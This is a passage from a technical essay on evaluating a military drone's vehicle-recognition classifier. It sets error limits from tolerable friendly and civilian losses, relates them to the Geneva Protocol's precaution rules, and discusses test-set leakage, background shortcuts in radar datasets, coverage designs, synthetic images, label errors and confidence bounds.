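Now suppose that one tank withdraws and harvest traffic raises the number of civilian vehicles to 200. The expected nominations become 0.95 for enemy tanks, 0.06 for friendly vehicles and 1.0 for civilian vehicles, so only 47 per cent are correct. An operator who learned on earlier missions that about four in five nominations were correct sees nothing on the screen to show the change. On a mission with no enemy tanks, every nomination is false.

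A commander who considers a false nomination 100 times as bad as a missed tank would want the classifier to nominate only vehicles with at least a 99 per cent chance of being enemy tanks. At least 99 per cent of its nominations would then be right. In these results only 78 per cent were right, so the classifier's threshold can be consistent only with treating a false nomination as at most about 3.6 times as bad as a missed tank ($k \le 3.6$).

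### From tolerable losses to an acceptance criterion

It is better to set a separate error limit for each class of vehicle, based on the losses the commander would accept, than to set a pass mark for the share of nominations that are correct. That share depends on the mix of vehicles, which testers don't control.

Suppose that commanders will tolerate one wrongful attack on a friendly vehicle in 1,000 missions, and that operators approve one in ten false nominations of friendly vehicles. The classifier may then falsely nominate one friendly vehicle per 100 missions. In 100 missions it encounters 300 friendly vehicles, so the highest permissible rate is

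$$f_F = \frac{\text{false nominations allowed}}{\text{missions} \times \text{friendly vehicles per mission}} = \frac{1}{100 \times 3} = \frac{1}{300} \approx 0.33\%$$

The classifier with a 2 per cent rate fails. It would falsely nominate six friendly vehicles in 100 missions, six times the limit.

An acceptance criterion must state both the limit and the statistical confidence required. The testers might have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the classifier falsely nominates no more than 0.33 per cent of friendly vehicles, which takes far more than 300 test encounters. They also need to record that this limit assumes three friendly vehicles per mission. If an armoured company moves into the sector and the drone meets ten per mission, the limit drops to 0.1 per cent, and a classifier that passed at 0.33 per cent may not meet it.

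One per 100 missions is an average. If each encounter carries an independent 1-in-300 risk, the chance of at least one false nomination of a friendly vehicle in 100 missions is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{300}\right)^{300} \approx 63\%$$

and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. Commanders who hear "one in a hundred missions" may imagine a long quiet period followed by a single error, and two errors in the first week would look to them like a broken promise. If what they want is a 90 per cent chance of no such error in 100 missions, the limit has to be about 1 in 2,850, or 0.035 per cent.

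The limit for civilian vehicles is lower, even when the commander tolerates more errors, because there are so many more of these vehicles. If the commander allows five false nominations of civilian vehicles per 100 missions, the limit is 5 in 9,500 encounters, or about 0.05 per cent. The drone's classifier has an error rate of 0.5 per cent for civilian vehicles, which is the lowest in the table but exceeds its limit by the widest margin, almost tenfold.

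There must also be a minimum detection rate, since a classifier that never nominated anything would satisfy both limits.

### The cost of withholding fire

A missed tank can go on to kill people. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrates this with a curve of total friendly losses. As an army tightens its precautions against friendly fire, friendly fire kills fewer of its soldiers and the enemy kills more. Total losses fall at first, then rise. The office therefore considers it unrealistic, and probably counterproductive, to aim for no fratricide.

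Real examples of the rising part of the curve are hard to prove. After the Gulf War, critics alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that the fighter later shot down an American jet. The US Department of Defense replied that a surface-to-air missile had probably destroyed the jet. A death caused by hesitation looks like any other death from enemy fire, so inquiries into fratricide will always record deaths from friendly fire better than deaths from hesitation.

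To see the size of the trade-off, suppose that the developers in the drone example raise the threshold. The detection rate falls to 80 per cent, and the false nomination rates fall to 0.3 per cent for friendly vehicles and 0.1 per cent for civilian ones.

| Over 100 typical missions | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks nominated, of 200 | 190 | 160 |
| Friendly vehicles falsely nominated, of 300 | 6 | 0.9 |
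| Civilian vehicles falsely nominated, of 9,500 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of nominations that are right | 78% | 94% |

The friendly rate is now within the 0.33 per cent limit, but the civilian rate is still twice its limit. The higher threshold spares about five friendly vehicles a false nomination but misses 30 more tanks, or about six for each friendly vehicle spared. A commander who counts only friendly losses could reasonably reject it, because six missed tanks may kill more soldiers than one false nomination that an operator will probably catch. If the 38 civilian vehicles spared are also counted, the ratio falls to 0.7 missed tanks for each false nomination avoided, and the higher threshold is better at any $k$ above 0.7. The choice of threshold can therefore depend on whether anyone has assigned a weight to civilian losses.

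Commanders can sometimes avoid the trade-off by gathering more information. If the drone flies closer, watches for longer or checks a report of friendly positions, it may reduce both kinds of error. This takes time, which is not always available. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that many of the American crews who fired on their own side in 1991 were in no imminent danger and could have been more deliberate. It also concedes that a slower advance might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement.

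### What the law of armed conflict requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, contains the main rules on choosing targets. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Three of its articles bear directly on misidentification:

- **Article 57** requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.
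- **Article 52** limits attacks on objects to those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether an object normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is being put to military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.
- **Article 50** requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status.

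These articles protect civilians and are the legal background to the civilian limit. They contain no rule against hitting one's own tanks by mistake, so the 0.33 per cent limit for friendly vehicles comes from an army's duty to its soldiers and allies.

The presumption in Article 52 applies only to an object that is known to be of a civilian kind but whose use is uncertain, such as a farm lorry that may be carrying ammunition. The duty to verify in Article 57 is more relevant when the question is whether a shape in a field is a tractor or a T-72. That duty falls on people, so a nomination cannot discharge it, though it can give them a reason to look harder.

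How much attackers must do depends on what is "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it understood this to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An operator with ten minutes and a zoom lens therefore has to do more than one with ten seconds. Attackers must also use what their own side already knows. In February 2026 an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the US target database still listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the database. As of June 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings. Better recognition of vehicles or buildings in images would not alone have corrected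 that record.

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether "doubt" and "feasible" can be converted into numbers. Those in favour point out that every classifier already has a threshold, which developers will choose for their own reasons if lawyers decline to discuss it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) complain that most existing frameworks state broad principles but lack concrete metrics.

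Shoker and Dorsey, however, warn in *Testing the Limits* that turning context-dependent judgments into numerical thresholds can narrow commanders' thinking and steer them towards the machine's choice. States have not agreed on how much doubt triggers the presumption in Article 50, either. Britain declared on ratification that the presumption applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The treaty does not equate substantial doubt with a figure such as 5 or 1 per cent.

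The objection is strongest against using an error rate to justify an individual attack. The legal test is what the attacker knew and could have found out about the vehicle in front of him, whereas an error rate is an average over many vehicles. An operator who had time to zoom in and chose not to is not excused because the classifier falsely nominates only one civilian vehicle in 2,000. A mediocre classifier can still be lawful to use as a cue if somebody properly checks what it finds. But a commander who relies on a nomination needs to know how often such nominations are wrong, which requires a number. Shoker and Dorsey themselves want states to prove before deployment, with context-specific tests, that such systems can operate within the law. Limits on error rates are a sensible part of that proof, but they cannot replace the judgment about each attack.

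### A trained crew as the standard

Many people would naturally require only that the classifier be no worse than a trained crew. If soldiers would otherwise do the same job, software that makes fewer errors should save lives, and rejecting it for being imperfect would lead to more deaths. The law does not require human gunners to be perfect. Under this standard, commanders also avoid the unpleasant task of announcing how many false nominations of friendly or civilian vehicles they would accept.

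But the comparison needs a baseline from crews working under the same conditions as the software. The Gulf War figures cannot provide it because they are shares of casualties. The crews' performance in that war would also be an odd standard, since it led Congress to ask for an inquiry.

Crews and software with the same error rate can also pose different risks. Suppose that both falsely nominate 1 friendly vehicle in 300. The crews differ in experience, fatigue and eyesight, so many of their errors will involve different vehicles. Every copy of the software has the same weights, so if one mistakes a CV90 with an overhead cage for a T-72, every drone that films such a vehicle from the same angle is likely to repeat the error until somebody notices. Reports of the same "tank" from several drones may then look like independent confirmation.

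Software also works faster. If it lets one operator cover ten times as many vehicles at the same error rate, it will produce ten times as many false nominations. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI decision-support tools with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. They also cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target during the war in Gaza. An error rate that is acceptable for a crew examining a few vehicles carefully may therefore be too high for a system that puts thousands in front of a hurried operator.

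Finally, the crew's performance is not a fixed legal standard, because Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the standard for an attacker's conduct by making further precautions feasible. An army whose classifier can catch its crews' mistakes may have to use it for that purpose, and could not then defend an error by arguing that an unaided crew would have made it too.

Comparing the classifier with trained crews is most useful alongside a fixed limit. The October drone's classifier would have to falsely nominate no more than 0.33 per cent of friendly vehicles and also do no worse than crews who watch the same video. Software with a rate of 0.5 per cent would exceed the limit even if the crews falsely nominated 1 per cent. A rate of 0.3 per cent would meet the limit, but the software would still fail if the crews' rate was 0.1 per cent, because it would be three times as likely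 as they were to nominate a friendly vehicle.

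## Choosing the test images

The claim about the October drone covers muddy T-72s, CV90s seen from behind, and combine harvesters 1,500 metres away in low sun. Test images can support that claim only if they show such vehicles in such conditions. They must also prevent the classifier from scoring well without recognising the vehicles, which many test sets fail to do.

### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US manual cited earlier for its rule on monitoring changes, distinguishes four datasets:

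| Dataset | Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the classifier's weights | Real or synthetic data; testers never use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Tuning the design | Comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Finding the trained classifier's capabilities and limits | May come from the same population; developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | Has no item in common with the other three; testers withhold it from the developers |

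The names are confusing because developers can see the manual's "test dataset" and may tune the classifier to it, so only the independent test set can support the claim that the classifier can tell enemy tanks from friendly and civilian vehicles.

The independent set should represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. It should also include out-of-distribution samples, which are unlike the training data. Some of these, such as a make of tractor that the developers never photographed, will lie inside the operating envelope and count towards the claim. Others, such as a field in fog, lie outside it. Testers should report results on these separately because they show how the software fails when somebody misuses it.

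An independent test set loses value each time testers use it. If developers learn which images the classifier got wrong, they can fix those cases and nothing else. Even a bare "fail" helps them if they try often enough. Suppose that an inadequate classifier has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit 20 inadequate versions, and luck is independent each time, the chance that at least one passes is

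$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time. Testers should judge each resubmitted version on the new images.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The October classifier falls within its scope, but a chatbot that tells an operator whether a picture shows a T-72 probably does not. The manual was still in force in July 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, showed it then with its original date and no amendments.

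### How a test set flatters a classifier

Data leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the classifier during training. This can easily happen by accident with video. If a team films 100 vehicles for 20 seconds each at 30 frames a second, it has 60,000 frames. Suppose it randomly assigns 80 per cent of them to training and the rest to testing. Each vehicle then has about 480 frames in training and 120 in the test, and nearly every test frame has an almost identical neighbour in the training data. A classifier that had merely memorised those 100 vehicles would score very well. To prevent this, the team has to assign all the frames of each vehicle to either training or testing. If it films the same tank again a week later, the new frames must go in the same set as the old ones, even if the tank has fresh mud on it.

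Radar images have the same problem. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random split puts nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. The standard split of ATRNet-STAR, the public set of 40 civilian vehicle models, still assigns 70 per cent of its images to training at random. One network scores 96.0 per cent on this split, probably in part because of near-duplicates.

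Filming everything at one proving ground can also inflate the score. An army may own only a few enemy tanks and keep them all at one training area. Suppose its captured T-72s stand on gravel and its Leopards stand on grass. A classifier that had learned "gravel means enemy" would be right every time. Withholding the test images from the developers would not expose the fault, because those images show the same gravel. The crews should move the vehicles so that the testers can film every class on every surface, and the testers should also film at a second site.

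A test set that copies the mission's mix of vehicles will contain too few friendly ones. In the October drone's typical mix, only 30 of 1,000 encounters are with friendly armoured vehicles. A classifier that falsely nominates 2 per cent of friendly vehicles, six times the limit, has a 55 per cent chance of making no such error in 30 encounters ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Testers should therefore decide how many vehicles of each class they need, and afterwards use the mission's mix to calculate what share of nominations would be right.

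The test also needs extra images of confusers, the civilian vehicles that resemble tanks to the classifier. Suppose a test includes 950 civilian vehicles, 10 of them combine harvesters, and the classifier nominates half of the combines and no other civilian vehicle. Its false nomination rate is 5 in 950, or 0.5 per cent. In a harvest week when 100 of the 950 are combines, the rate rises to 5.3 per cent. The testers would have predicted this rise if they had deliberately filmed more combines and reported the rate for each type of vehicle.

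Friendly vehicles must also appear from the same angles as enemy ones. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* trained a network on ATRNet-STAR images taken at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, but left out the 60-degree images of 10 of the 40 vehicle models. At 60 degrees, the network identified those 10 correctly only 9.0 per cent of the time and assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the 30 models in its 60-degree training images. A network trained without any 60-degree images did better on the same task, at 22.4 per cent. The first network had apparently learned that anything viewed from 60 degrees must be one of the 30.

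An army could easily create such a gap by training a classifier on drone footage of enemy tanks and ground-level photographs of its own. The classifier may then report friendly tanks as enemy ones in images taken from above.

### The network that learned the weather

Computer scientists often illustrate these dangers with a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network sorted every photograph correctly, including those the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

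The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions contradict each other. In one, the network used the angle of the shadows, because the army had its tanks out only in the morning. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. In other versions, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood. One computing textbook presents the story as fact, but Branwen and others searched for years without finding an original report. A version printed in 1992, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, already calls the story a "legend".

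Little of the legend is documented. In the 1960s the computer scientist Edward Fredkin attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described a network that detected tanks in a picture. By his own account, written about half a century later, Fredkin suggested that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen considers this remark the probable origin of the legend, but also found that the researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

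A companion story, about a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, has a real source. People who retell it often leave out that the researchers trained the network badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

Branwen accepts that biased datasets are a problem but thinks the tank story exaggerates it, and recommends using real examples instead. The MSTAR radar images are a good one.

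### What the ground reveals in MSTAR

Clutter, the radar return from the ground and vegetation around a vehicle, should contain no information about whether the vehicle is a T-72 or a bulldozer. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and co-authors showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned that such scores might not carry over to real conditions.

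*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* repeated the test with a modern network. Each MSTAR image is 128 pixels square, with the vehicle in the middle. The paper blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels in both training and testing, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle out of ten possibilities 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

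Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks rely on clutter when the vehicle is visible. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. It averages what a region adds to the network's score for the correct class over every order in which the regions could be revealed. If $v$ is that score when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise replaces the rest, the value for clutter ($C$), given the target vehicle ($T$) and shadow ($S$), is

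$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}[v(C)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(CT)-v(T)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(CS)-v(S)] + \tfrac{1}{3}[v(CTS)-v(TS)]$$

Across eight networks, clutter's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. Four of the eight are shown here:

| Network | Test accuracy | Vehicle's share | Shadow's share | Clutter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 97.2% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| A-ConvNet | 95.7% | 45% | 20% | 36% |
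| ResNet50 | 98.0% | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 98.2% | 27% | 23% | 50% |

The most accurate of the eight networks relied most on clutter and least on the vehicles, so an evaluator who chose by test score would have picked it.

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to brightness. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but grass varies in height, density and water content, so each class had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness. That ratio was nearly the same in the training and test images. When the researchers randomised it, the networks relied less on clutter, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

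Despite these results, a network can learn to recognise the vehicles themselves. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a network trained and tested on the vehicles alone scored 98.5 per cent. But a network trained on whole images may never learn to do this. The same paper cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who took a network trained on whole images and removed the clutter only from the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Some of that fall may have occurred because the altered images looked unlike those used in training.

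Researchers disagree about whether removing the background from the training images helps. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that a network trained on vehicles alone did significantly better than one trained on whole images. But the 98.5 per cent above is slightly worse than the 99.1 per cent that the same type of network reached on whole images. The benefit is clearer on scenes absent from the training data. On such scenes in ATRNet-STAR, accuracy was 22.8 per cent with whole images and 30.8 per cent with vehicles alone.

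A classifier can still identify vehicles from the background when the images come from several places, if all of those places appear in both training and testing. ATRNet-STAR covers five scenes, and on its standard split a network given only the background picked the right vehicle model out of 40 in 63.3 per cent of images.

Testers can run the same check on their own images before using them. They blank out every vehicle, train a network on what remains, and see whether it can predict the class better than chance. If it can, the background reveals the class, and they need to film again with the vehicles in different places.

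### Which combinations the images contain

Testers cannot film all 59,049 combinations of ten factors with three settings each, so they have to choose a subset. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, criticised the usual practice of changing one factor at a time from a standard condition. Such tests show the separate effects of mud and low sun, but not their combined effect.

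Combinatorial coverage measures such gaps. It is the share of all possible combinations of a given size that appear at least once in a dataset. Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and co-authors brought the idea from software testing to machine learning. For pairs of settings,

$$\text{pair coverage} = \frac{\text{different pairs of settings in the dataset}}{\text{all possible pairs of settings}}$$

Three factors for the October drone might be mud (clean or muddy), sun (high or low) and range (near or far). A team that changes one factor at a time would film four conditions: clean, high sun, near; muddy, high sun, near; clean, low sun, near; and clean, high sun, far.

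| Factors | Pairs in the test set | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mud and sun | Clean + high, muddy + high, clean + low | Muddy + low |
| Mud and range | Clean + near, muddy + near, clean + far | Muddy + far |
| Sun and range | High + near, low + near, high + far | Low + far |

The set contains 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so its coverage is 75 per cent. Each missing pair combines two hard conditions. If the team replaced the easiest condition (clean, high sun, near) with the hardest (muddy, low sun, far), it would cover all 12 pairs and still film only four conditions. Higdon recommends such designs, called fractional factorials. He demonstrated them on simulated test results, so his thesis does not show how much they would improve a real programme.

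The number of test conditions saved grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with three settings each have 405 pairs of settings, and about 15 well-chosen conditions can include them all. The Department of Defense suggests a related measure as one possible criterion for whether test data are sufficient, based on which combinations are present or absent compared with the real environment. Testers can also compare datasets by counting pairs. They can use pairs that appear in the test images but not in the training images to measure how the classifier performs on new combinations. If a pair is in the envelope but not in the test images, there is no direct evidence for that part of the claim.

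Full pair coverage is a weak requirement. A single encounter with a muddy tank in low sun is enough to cover that pair, but it provides almost no information about an error rate. Combinations of three settings may also be missing. The improved set above includes only four of the eight possible combinations, and it lacks the easiest condition.

The count can also hide a gap between classes. Suppose every muddy vehicle in the test is an enemy tank and every clean one is friendly or civilian. The set may still contain all 12 pairs, and a classifier that relied only on mud to identify enemy tanks would get a perfect score. If the testers add the vehicle's class as a fourth factor, the pair "muddy + friendly" will be counted as missing.

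Higdon recommends recording conditions in detail, including those that the testers did not control. If testers log the exact viewing angle instead of "side", an analyst may find that errors that looked random all occurred at one angle.

### What simulated images can prove

Simulation is an attractive way to fill the gaps because it can produce images of a muddy T-90 in low sun without anyone having to photograph a real one. The manual allows synthetic data even in the independent test set, but requires test plans to state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic.

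The US Air Force's SAMPLE dataset allows a direct comparison of measured and synthetic images. It pairs measured MSTAR images of ten classes of vehicle with synthetic ones. To produce the synthetic images, researchers made computer models of the vehicles and simulated the paths of radar waves reflecting off them, using the same viewing direction, elevation and vehicle configuration as in the measured images.

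Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, trained more than thirty types of network on 806 of the synthetic images and tested them on 539 measured ones. Before training, he imitated the flaws of measured images by randomly shifting the vehicle off centre, blurring the focus, adding clutter and swapping some bright pixels with their neighbours. Several networks designed for ordinary photographs did fairly well, but only if he first compressed the wide range of radar brightness. Results varied from one training run to the next, so he trained each network 100 times and reported the average and the spread.

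That experiment shows that synthetic images can help train a classifier, but the evidence that the classifier works still comes from the 539 measured images. Testing on synthetic images is harder to justify, because a simulator leaves out whatever its designers did not know or could not model. For example, if it renders mud only as a brown coating, a classifier can pass the simulated tests and still fail on real vehicles, where mud also fills the gaps between the wheels.

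Testers can check the simulator by running the finished classifier on matched pairs of measured and synthetic images. If it mistakes 2 per cent of friendly vehicles for enemy tanks in the measured images but only 0.1 per cent in the synthetic ones, the simulator lacks something that confuses the classifier. If the two rates agree, testers have some reason to trust the simulator, but only in conditions for which they have measured images, and they need simulation most in conditions for which they have none.

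Newer methods have not removed this difficulty. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* suggests filling gaps in a library of radar images with simulated ones, but cautions that simulated and measured images still differ. The 2026 work on class-specific diffusion models, mentioned earlier, used an image generator to improve the detection of military vehicles when real pictures were scarce. Such a generator learns from existing pictures. If none of them shows a T-90 under an overhead cage, its image of one is a guess, and a classifier's success on that image is weak evidence that it would recognize the real vehicle.

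A failure on a synthetic image is more useful, because it shows what to look for in the field. Testers should count results on real and synthetic images separately. If a classifier falsely nominates none of 900 synthetic friendly vehicles and two of 100 real ones, the pooled rate is 0.2 per cent, within the October drone's limit of 0.33 per cent, but the rate on real vehicles is 2 per cent.

### Ground truth and labelling errors

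Ground truth is the record of what each vehicle actually was. The best way to get it is to stage the test. The testers note each vehicle's registration number, log its position by satellite navigation and photograph it from close up, so that the label does not depend on the test images. This is usually impossible with combat footage, so analysts have to label the vehicles by eye from the same images that the classifier processes.

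Even staged data can contain approximations. Li and colleagues took their outlines of vehicle, shadow and clutter from three-dimensional computer models and acknowledge that some outlines do not fully match the radar images. The manual calls for "data cards", documents that record, for example, where the data came from and how people labelled them.

A few wrong labels can swamp a low error rate. Let $e$ be the share of vehicles labelled "civilian" that are really enemy tanks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the true false nomination rate. Then

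$$\text{measured rate} = (1-e)\,f + e\,d$$

The labels' error rate must be considerably lower than the limit they are used to check. The October drone's limit on false nominations of civilian vehicles is about 0.05 per cent. If one "civilian" label in 1,000 belongs to an enemy tank, a classifier that detects 95 per cent of enemy tanks and never nominates a civilian vehicle will have a measured false nomination rate of about 0.095 per cent and fail the test.

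Wrong labels can also hide errors, which is more dangerous. Suppose a classifier encounters 1,000 friendly vehicles and falsely nominates 10 of them, a rate of 1 per cent. Eight of the 10 are CV90s under overhead cages, and the analysts, who see the same blurred shapes, also label them as enemy tanks. The results then show 992 friendly vehicles with two false nominations, or 0.2 per cent. The classifier appears to meet its limit because its eight worst errors count as correct detections.

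Two analysts should label each vehicle independently, without seeing the classifier's output, and a third should settle disagreements. Some vehicles will remain uncertain. Dropping them makes the error rate look too low, because a vehicle that people cannot identify is probably hard for software too. It is better to calculate the error rate twice, once counting every uncertain vehicle as an error and once counting none. If the maximum acceptable error rate falls between the two results, the test has not shown whether the classifier meets it.

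Checking labels after the test can introduce another bias. Developers have a strong incentive to challenge labels that contradict the classifier, and they will sometimes be right, but nobody has the same incentive to question labels that agree with it. If reviewers recheck only the disagreements, they will remove labelling mistakes that hurt the score and keep those that help it. They should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, starting with the nominations that the test counted as correct.

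## Calculating what a test result proves

Suppose the October drone's classifier is tested on 300 friendly armoured vehicles and nominates none of them. Its measured false nomination rate is zero, but its true rate could be higher. A classifier with a true rate of 1 in 300, the highest that the commander's tolerable losses allow, would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same result. Testers therefore need to calculate the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the result.

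### When the classifier makes no errors

Let $p$ be the true error rate. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in another, the chance of no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication and may conclude that it does not happen. The paper advises using it for more than 30 cases, though at 20 cases it still gives 15 per cent, compared with the exact figure of 14 per cent. For the drone's 300 error-free encounters, the bound is about 1 per cent, three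 times the limit.

Testers can rearrange the formula to find how many encounters they need. The table also shows how many more they need if they allow one or two errors.

| Highest acceptable rate | Trials, no errors | Trials, one error | Trials, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.33% (October limit, friendly vehicles) | 898 | 1,422 | 1,887 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
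| 0.053% (October limit, civilian vehicles) | 5,691 | 9,012 | 11,960 |

Very low limits become impossible to test directly. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. It estimates that human drivers have at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, so showing that a self-driving car is no worse would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

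The 95 per cent means that a classifier whose error rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A classifier that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If developers submitted 100 classifiers with error rates exactly at the limit, about five would pass, although none of them would be better than the limit.

A test that allows no errors is the shortest, but it fails many good classifiers. One with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, less than a third of the limit, has a 59 per cent chance of making at least one error in 898 encounters. If the testers plan 2,324 encounters and allow three errors, the same classifier passes 79 per cent of the time, and one at the limit still passes only 5 per cent of the time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) plans tests of a car's perception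 system in this way, using the smallest sample that gives a good enough system at least an 80 per cent chance of passing.

### When it makes some errors

For $k$ errors in $n$ trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer. With $k = 0$ the equation reduces to the one above. (A two-sided 95 per cent interval puts 2.5 per cent at each end, so its upper end is higher, at about $3.7/n$ when there are no errors. Test reports should state which kind they use.)

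The second classifier in the confusion-matrix example falsely nominated one friendly vehicle in 100, a measured rate of 1 per cent, but the upper bound on the true rate is 4.7 per cent. Testers need a lower bound for a detection rate. The first classifier nominated 180 of 200 enemy tanks, a measured rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent.

Researchers often leave such bounds out. Kerekes (2008) complains that target-detection studies present their rates as precise values with no error bars, even though many analyse only one or two images.

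Others use a simpler formula based on the bell curve, but it fails for rates near 0 or 100 per cent, which matter most here. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, the formula gives $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With no errors the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved the classifier perfect. Higdon, who describes this formula as usual in target-recognition testing, applied it to simulated data and got an interval of 93 to 102 per cent for the detection rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) reports that in some simulations with samples of fewer than 50 and high success rates, the formula's "95 per cent" intervals contained the true rate 60 per cent of the time or less.

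Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, but they are somewhat too wide. In *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, Ross (2001) calculates that conventional methods, including Clopper-Pearson, can need 10 to 15 per cent more samples than a Bayesian method he proposes, because they are less accurate. That is a modest amount of extra testing to put a limit on the risk of attacking one's own side.

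### Why 3,000 video frames are not 3,000 trials

Suppose a drone makes 30 passes, each over a different friendly vehicle, and records 100 frames per pass. The classifier makes no errors in the 3,000 frames. If the frames were independent trials, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.1 per cent.

But each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that in 555 videos from a public collection, the areas containing objects overlapped by an average of 94.4 per cent from one frame to the next. If the classifier gets one frame of a CV90 right, it will probably get the next one right too, so the second frame adds little evidence.

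The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the outcomes in two frames of the same pass go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The outcome in one frame has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair of frames has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds these up for repeated attempts at one problem, and the same sum applies to the $m$ frames of a pass:

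$$\text{variance of the number of errors} = m\,p(1-p)\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

Without correlation the variance would be $m\,p(1-p)$. The bracket, known as the design effect, is the factor by which correlation inflates it. Dividing the total number of frames $N$ by that factor gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{3000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 59$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 59 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 4.9 per cent.

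| Correlation within a pass | Effective sample size | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A faster camera would hardly help. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, recording 1,000 frames per pass instead of 100 raises the effective sample size only from 59.4 to 59.9. That size can never exceed the number of passes divided by $\rho$, which is 60 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for human ratings, where beyond a certain point even infinitely many judgments would not be enough.

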